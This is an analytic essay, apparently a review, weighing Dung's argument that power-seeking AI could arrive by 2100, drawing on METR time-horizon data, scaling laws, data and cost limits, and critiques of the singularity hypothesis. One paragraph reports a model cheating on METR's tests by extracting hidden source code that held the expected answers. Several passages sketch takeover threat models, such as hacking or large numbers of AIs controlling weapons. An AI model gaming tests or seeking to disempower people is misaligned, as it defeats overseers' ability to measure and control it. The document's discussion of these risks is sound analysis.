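The number of hours is much less clear. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its tasks include some that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

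The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks for the November update. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for that update.

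### Who bears the burden of proof

Dung's other argument starts from the breadth of the improvement:

1. Scores on virtually all interesting tests have improved greatly as models grew.
2. Nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve with scale.
3. So the best-supported hypothesis is that further scaling will lead to AGI.
4. Anyone who disagrees must therefore say which capacities are missing and why more scale is unlikely to produce them.

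Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two alone, because a capacity can improve with scale and still level off below the human standard. Step 2 is also weak evidence unless researchers would probably have noticed a missing capacity. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough. If it isn't, some capacity is missing, and researchers had a 50% chance of finding it by now. Since they haven't found one, the doubter should raise the 20% to 33%. If researchers had only a 10% chance of finding it, the doubter should raise the 20% to 22%. The second case is more realistic for abilities such as judgement, since people mostly build tests for things they can score automatically.

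How much each side has to prove depends on how much it claims. A critic who is nearly certain that language models will never lead to AGI needs to explain what the models lack. A critic who merely finds the evidence inconclusive does not, because the timing premise is part of Dung's argument and he has to support it. But he claims only "a significant probability" of AGI by 2100, which needs much less support than a prediction that it will arrive in 2030.

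### Emergent abilities

Part of Dung's evidence is that larger models have gained qualitatively new abilities. He cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tests, such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply, which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

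Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its score is q⁵. As q rises steadily, the score shoots up:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
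|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in models' arithmetic scores became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers did not show that every jump is an artefact of scoring, and they did not dispute that larger models can do things smaller ones can't.

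Dung can accept this, because his argument requires that systems keep improving, not that they improve unexpectedly. Smooth improvement would even make extrapolation safer. But he would have to give up the suggestion that a capacity smaller models lack entirely might suddenly appear in a larger one. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right way to judge danger, because a program for breaking into a computer usually doesn't work if it is only 90% correct. A steady gain in underlying skill could therefore still produce a fairly abrupt gain in what a system can do.

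### The capacities critics said were missing

Dung lists several capacities that critics thought language models lacked and argues that the models of 2023 already had versions of them. The later evidence varies by capacity.

**Compositionality** is the ability to combine known parts into new wholes. Dung cites a paper by Press and colleagues, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), but its main result is awkward for him. Press and colleagues asked questions that required putting two facts together, and measured how often a model that knew both facts still got the answer wrong. In the GPT-3 family this happened about 40% of the time, and larger models did no better. Prompting the models to write out intermediate steps narrowed the gap, and later "reasoning" models learned to do this at length. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,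 a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Solving such problems takes long chains of dependent steps, so this failure has largely disappeared, though much of the improvement came from a change in method.

**Causal models** represent what causes what. Early results on whether language models have them conflicted. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), whom Dung cites, found that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two things causes the other in 97% of cases. But the pairs were familiar ones, such as altitude and temperature, so the model may have been recalling text it had read. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) used abstract variables to prevent such recall, and the seventeen models they tested did little better than chance.

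A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into a game-like environment with no instructions, so it has to act to find out how things work. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions in September and 99.9% under a second set of conditions that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The standard test deletes a model's reasoning after every move so that systems from different companies can be compared fairly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

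The lower score is the right one for ranking models, but the higher one seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, since anyone using it for work would let it remember. Either score shows that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. However, ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of AGI. Its reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that the environments are closed and deterministic and so miss much of the complexity of the real world.

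**Learning from few examples** was often called a weakness of AI models because they train on far more text than anyone could read. Dung answers that a trained model picks up new tasks quickly, and results on ARC-AGI-3 support this. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. But this is learning within a single session. It does not show that a model can be trained on as little data as a child learns from, or that it can build up skill over months in a job.

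**Embodiment** means having a body with which to perceive and act. Dung points to early experiments in which language models directed robots or simulated agents. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that RT-2, a robot controller built on a model trained on web text and images, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. The improvement started from a low level, and the recent tests of language models mostly take place on a screen. The lack of a body matters more for HLMI than for PAI, because hacking, strategy and persuasion don't require one.

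None of these capacities has turned out to be a fixed barrier. Critics have also argued that no amount of scaling could be enough, and test results can't settle those arguments.

### Open-ended work

The clearest remaining weakness is in work that has no answer key. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

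In another METR study, agents worked on a research problem where progress is easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it called this figure very uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Above a certain budget, which was at most $3,300, the money was better spent on people than on models. Newer models still did better than older ones, which fits Dung's claim that everything improves. The tests that METR's staff rejected provide no trend to extrapolate, because models scored zero on them.

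AI can speed up research without this kind of judgement as long as people supply it. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, but that its researchers remained in control (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). An AI trying to disempower humanity would have to supply this judgement itself.

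### From test scores to power

A long time horizon is only indirect evidence of the superiority that PAI requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, attacked METR's chart in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the chart appeared in 2025. He praised the care that went into the tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long they take humans, and to counting a model as able to do tasks it fails half the time. He also thought the forecasts people drew from the chart were absurd for systems that could not reliably count the letters in a word.

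The evidence on the first objection differs by field. Nguyen and Fithian found that how long METR's software tasks take humans predicts AI success well overall, but not for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. They also cite studies where human time predicts success poorly, covering video understanding and a wide range of economically useful tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, defends the measure in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) as the most useful way to make test results intuitive. She adds that her forecasts for software in 2026 looked much too cautious within about a month. That is a good reason to expect fast progress in software, but it doesn't answer Marcus's doubts about other fields.

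Witkin's objection to the 50% standard in *Against the METR graph* affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. Although he is otherwise hostile to the chart, he accepts that models improve at a similar rate when the standard is 80%, with much shorter horizons. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, managed at least 16 hours at 50% but only about 4 hours at 80%.

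The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average across tasks. A model can typically do some tasks of a given length almost every time and others almost never, so letting it try again helps less than the average suggests. METR ran models several times on the same task. If each run's chance of success were the one given by the fitted curve, about 60% of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

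Newer models still vary from one attempt to the next. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. The model answered 62.5% of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, since it could have answered each of the other questions correctly on up to four attempts.

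Reliability matters more for some kinds of power than for others. A hacker can fail many times and need only one success, but an AI trying to seize control might alert people with its first visible failure. Dung's definition of "capable" also requires that the AI's attempt would succeed.

The tests also have faults. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems, and Astra's 98% is on the corrected version. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training, but a model can still cheat during the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases, so it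 was of little use as a measure of honest problem-solving. However, finding and exploiting flaws in a test is a skill that a dangerous system would need.

Real work is also messier than test tasks. Witkin stresses that a computer scores METR's tasks, that they involve no other agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. According to the review on emptysqua.re, METR's researchers rated tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on the messier ones.

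In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam tries to measure the difference using data on how staff at Google and OpenAI use AI in their own research. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the projected horizons would still be three or four times as long.

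Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. The improvement was larger at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 35% success rate in October on tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long.

Even Naam's full gap matters little to a premise dated 2070 or 2100 if progress continues. A factor of 41 is between five and six doublings, or about 19 months at METR's latest rate. If each doubling took ten times as long in real work, closing the gap would still take only about 16 years. A delay that long would make a forecast for 2030 wrong. This arithmetic works only for tasks that a trend already covers, which leaves out the judgement that METR's staff found lacking.

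Current systems come closest to PAI in hacking. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software, and that in OpenAI's tests it found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. These are OpenAI's own claims, and they don't compare Astra with the best human teams. If they are accurate, Astra may already meet Dung's definition of PAI in one domain while still falling short of people at work that calls for judgement. Dung says only that many kinds of PAI could disempower humanity. A system that excels at hacking but has poor judgement seems unlikely to be one of them, so the arrival of the first PAI would not by itself make his premise 1 true.

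## Limits to scaling and arguments that general AI is out of reach

Models have become more capable partly because developers have kept multiplying the compute they use. Critics of scaling argue that this can't go on long enough to produce AGI. A few authors argue that nobody can build AGI at all, or at least not by machine learning.

### What the scaling law costs

In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a language model's loss falls with the 0.05 power of its training compute. To halve the loss, a developer therefore has to multiply compute by a factor x, where

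x^0.05 = 2, so x = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

Halving a model's loss again takes another millionfold increase in compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, that this is a very poor rate of return. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given loss, but he says they leave the scaling exponent unchanged, so each further halving still takes a million times more compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had achieved one halving and that by the third it would probably be "game over". Lu (2026) concludes in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that progress can continue only if developers keep doubling how efficiently they use their hardware.

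Even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word, so some loss will remain however much compute a developer uses. Ord's factor of a million assumes that all of the loss can be removed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits a formula that includes a minimum loss. On its figures, the loss above that minimum falls with roughly the 0.15 power of compute, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, far less than a million. Ord calls these results worse than those of Kaplan and colleagues, which is true of the total loss, because it falls more and more slowly as it nears the minimum.

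Neither formula predicts that progress will stop. The writer Gwern points out in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns have diminished all along, so it would be news only if a model did worse than the known law predicts.

Dung's argument depends on what a ten-billion-fold increase in compute over 75 years would achieve. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it would multiply the loss by 10^−0.5, or about 0.32. The same formula gives a drop of only about a third from GPT-2 to the much more capable GPT-4, which took roughly 5,000 times the compute. A ten-billion-fold increase amounts to 2.7 steps of that size. Whether this would be enough depends on how much ability improves with each fall in loss.

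### Small gains in accuracy, longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made up of short questions hide much of the benefit of scaling. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then

H = ln s / ln p

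| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The gain is small only in percentage points, because a model that is already accurate must halve its error rate to double the length of task it can complete. If errors on steps fell as slowly as loss does in Kaplan and colleagues' results, each doubling would take a million times the compute, and the argument would fail as a reply to Ord. In practice, ability has improved much faster with compute than loss has. METR's time horizon rose 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 while compute rose about 5,000-fold, so each doubling took between three and four times the compute. Compute alone would have achieved less, since better data and training methods also contributed.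 Ord allows that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can carry out a simple plan. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best of those answering without written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. The models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, which contradicts the formula's assumption that accuracy stays constant. Making models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn when it reasoned first.

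This is good evidence that long tasks can become feasible quite quickly once single steps are reliable. It doesn't show that models will learn to plan, since the researchers supplied the plan.

### The cost of running models

A developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for the model's reasoning every time someone asks a question. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord 2025) argues that progress increasingly depends on spending more on this reasoning. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times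 as much to answer. Ord concludes that this lengthens timelines.

A later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord 2025), estimates what an hour of AI work costs, counting hours by how long the task would take a person. Ord used a chart from METR on which a human programmer costs about $120 an hour. Each model is cheapest at a certain task length, and its hourly cost rises steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, its full horizon, where it failed half the time. If the pattern continued, METR's trend would show when AI can first do a task at any price, and affordable AI would arrive later. Ord calls the evidence moderate. It covers only a few models, and he suspects that METR's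 prices for OpenAI's models were too high.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt 2026) suggests comparing the cost of using AI for a task with the cost of having a person do it. If a new model does tasks twice as long for twice the money, it hasn't become less competitive with people. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but his graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. He also notes that METR didn't try to find the cheapest way for a model to do each task, so its chart probably overstates costs. Ord accepted this last point.

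The cost of reaching a given level of ability has meanwhile fallen fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. The April 2025 model generated 43 million tokens, while the December 2025 model generated 5 million and cost about a third as much. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, so a job costing $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. It warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. It also considers Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning uncertain, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts.

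High running costs matter less to Dung's premise than to a company choosing between software and staff, because an AI that could overpower humanity would be just as dangerous if it cost more per hour than a programmer. But running costs do affect Dung's argument that the compute used to train a powerful system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute to perform at its best, the same compute could run only thousands. At the rates Epoch AI gives, costs would fall enough to offset this in two or three years.

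### Data, electricity, chips and money

Ord says in *The Scaling Paradox* that if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, scaling can continue until something other than money runs out. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated when that might happen by working out how large a single training run each non-financial constraint would allow by the end of the decade.

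| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible under these combined limits. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits.

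In 2025, developers were on course to reach a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so training compute would have to grow 400-fold in five years, or about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth since 2020. Money looks like the harder problem. If $1 billion bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and prices halve every two and a half years, the 2030 run would cost about $125 billion.

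OpenAI has argued that revenue will pay for growth of this kind, and has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online exchange with readers, Ord doubts that more compute caused the revenue and thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. If he is right, developers can't count on a tenfold larger training run to bring in ten times the income.

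Text is scarcer over the longer period that Dung's argument covers. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the most from extra compute by increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. A ten-billion-fold increase in compute would then require about 100,000 times as much data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so developers would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, one five-thousandth of that, and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Even if the compute is available, as Dung's second step claims, the scaling laws he cites may therefore stop applying, because they hold only when data is not in short supply.

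Besides text written by people, models can learn from video, text written by other models, and tasks that a computer can check, but all of these have drawbacks. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost the rarer features of the original data, though other researchers later found that keeping the human text in the training data can prevent this. Reinforcement learning needs no human text, but Ord points out that it mostly helps with tasks whose results a computer can check, so progress on benchmarks is now weaker evidence of other abilities than it used to be.

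In February 2026, Ord expected high-quality text to run short, reinforcement learning to have room for perhaps another hundredfold increase, and progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He guessed that scaling would then matter about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He allowed that new kinds of scaling might keep replacing exhausted ones, as successive technologies did for computer chips. His forecast is a much stronger reason to doubt AGI by 2030 than by 2100, because the seventy years in between leave time for slow growth and new methods.

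### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each happens at its own speed. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of legal research, where creating a new language model is invention, building a research tool on it is application, and persuading law firms to use the tool is adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as one precedent. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In an interview with O'Reilly, one of the two said that even application was at an early stage, since users expect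 software to behave the same way every time and language models don't.

Most of this concerns deployment, while Dung's premise 1 concerns what people could build. A laboratory might have an AI capable of disempowering humanity years before law firms had adapted to an earlier model. The argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society. Carlsmith's 65% is based partly on such a forecast. If adoption takes decades, transformative AI could come long after APS systems.

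Slow adoption could still delay the capability that Dung means, because the success of an attempt to disempower humanity depends on what the AI can reach. If hospitals, armies and power companies adopted AI slowly, the same system would have access to less. But it might break into their computers, so slow adoption offers less protection from a system that is very good at hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can acquire certain skills only through real-world experience, and that safety limits how fast developers can collect it. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to build up road experience gradually. And they predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because much of the uncertainty would remain however intelligent the forecaster is. AI forecasters have since matched or slightly passed the best humans on ordinary questions,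 which is compatible with the prediction. If intelligence has similar limits in strategy and politics, superhuman intelligence would give an AI less power than Dung supposes.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the timing premise for any date. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues, in outline:

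1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that keeps changing its own parts and rules, has no fixed boundary and behaves differently in each new context. The solar system is not complex in this sense, and physicists can predict it with a few equations. They argue that a machine learning model is reliable only when new cases resemble the examples it was trained on, and that a complex system keeps producing cases that differ from those examples.

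The conclusion follows only if a machine has to reproduce the brain's behaviour to be as intelligent as a person. Aircraft fly without reproducing the behaviour of birds. Landgrebe and Smith's objection applies to Chalmers's argument from brain emulation, because an emulation does have to copy the brain closely. It applies much less to Dung's argument, since nobody who trains a language model begins with a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's point about examples does apply to such training, but if it means that a machine can't cope with anything new, it implies the same about people, who also learn from a limited past and make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A machine would only have to do better than they do.

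Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master language, so language is a fair test of their argument. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and language models have since learned to converse fluently on almost any subject. The models sometimes lose track or invent facts, so a defender could say that they still haven't mastered language. But that is a weaker claim than the argument was meant to prove, and it is hard to see why a system that good couldn't be dangerous. Landgrebe and Smith also agree that machines can surpass people at narrow tasks. PAI requires superiority only in some domains that confer power, so they would need a separate argument that none of those domains is narrow enough for machines to surpass people in it.

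### The intractability proof

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human-like AI is possible in principle but claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce it in any practical amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. They show that a fast method for this task could be turned into a fast method for a problem in the class known as NP-hard. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists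 for NP-hard problems. If they are right, the engineer has no fast method either, and real engineers can't do better because they work under worse conditions.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects mainly that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns with no useful regularities. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard in general, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip design.

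Guerzhoy adds that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. A repaired proof would also have to account for the learning system's built-in bias towards some patterns over others, which is a large part of why machine learning works. These objections seem decisive against the proof as it stands, though they don't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even if repaired, such a proof would concern AI that behaves like people, whereas Dung's premise requires only AI that can defeat them.

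### The technical plateau and other routes

One argument for a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard, is that "superintelligence" may not be a coherent idea. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain that intelligence consists of many abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, which may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. They mention Bostrom's reply that a mind that thought exactly as humans do, but a trillion times faster, would clearly be superintelligent.

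They raise three challenges to the plateau. First, AI at roughly human level might improve itself until it became superintelligent, though critics dispute this. Second, even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems could come into conflict with people and win. Third, the evidence from scaling suggests that human-level AI is coming.

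The point about numbers is the most useful to Dung, because it doesn't depend on the coherence of superintelligence or on self-improvement. It does depend on running costs, and on people putting AI in control, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen slowly. Ord's work weakens the evidence from scaling, though a slowdown is not a plateau. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set an even stricter standard for a plateau. If fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as one, because the systems would have proved powerful enough to cause extinction.

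Dung replies to doubts about scaling that researchers may find another way to build AGI before 2100, but he doesn't say what it would be. Ord supports this possibility by arguing that some method of learning must be far more efficient than the present one, since people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. If someone found such a method, they could use it immediately in the data centres built for scaling.

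How much this adds depends on the chance of a discovery that nobody can yet describe. The simple version of Davidson's formula, which uses only the length of time that researchers have been trying, gave 18% for AGI by 2100. Suppose a reader gives scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI by then and uses Davidson's figure for the case where it fails:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.18 ≈ 0.43

The 18% may be too high, because the failure of scaling would suggest that the problem is harder than people thought, or too low, because the simple version leaves out the growth in researchers and compute. A reader who thought scaling had no chance would still be left with 18%. To get below 10%, she would also need a reason to think the other routes are closed, and among the arguments here, Landgrebe and Smith's is the only one meant to provide it.

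## Diminishing returns and the singularity hypothesis

AI might also become dangerous by improving itself. According to the singularity hypothesis, self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans, because each system will help design a more intelligent successor. If this is right, forecasts that assume research continues at a human pace put very capable AI too late, perhaps by decades.

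In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis, which he divides into three claims: the general intelligence of AI systems will grow, this growth will accelerate, and it will continue until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which would be a complete break in human history. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes only the claims about growth. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper of the same title, he called the growth assumptions "implausible", which he softened to "undersupported" in the published abstract.

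The hypothesis requires growth that is very fast and long-lasting. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. Most defenders therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad warns against extrapolating such curves. A famous model from 1960 implied that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

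### How Chalmers and Bostrom argue for it

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines". This alone doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because the improvements could shrink. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the total would never reach twice the first improvement.

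Chalmers fills this gap with his proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At exactly 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. That is about six years if each generation takes a month and 73 years if each takes a year, so the thesis gives a date only when combined with an assumption about how long generations take.

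His evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was small, but it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Intelligence and design ability are therefore different things, and the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

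Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* uses a formula:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence I. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. Bostrom goes further and supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

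dI/dt = I × I = I²

and this is hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold shortly before the eighteenth month and becomes infinite at eighteen months.

Thorstad examines each reason Bostrom gives for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. He accepts that a brain emulation would be easy to refine once it existed, that systems could learn from larger collections of text, and that they could run on better hardware. But he sees no reason to think these improvements would bring rapid progress for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that AI might begin to improve quickly once its general reasoning reached some level. Thorstad says these suggestions merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

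Bostrom appeals to history to argue that recalcitrance will fall. He asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he says is in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind these advances was not constant and that hardware capacity is not the same as intelligence.

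### Thorstad's evidence on growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. One is that growth this extreme has a low prior probability, so the burden is on defenders to provide unusually strong evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow.

The most important reason to doubt the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find. Per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, companies obtained more than forty new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because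 it comes from the problem and not from who works on it.

Bottlenecks are another reason. Suppose AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. The whole process then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

This is about 5 when s is 10, about 9 when s is 100, and never more than 10. Thorstad applies the point to algorithms and to hardware, where mining materials and building factories take time. He next cites physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

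Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

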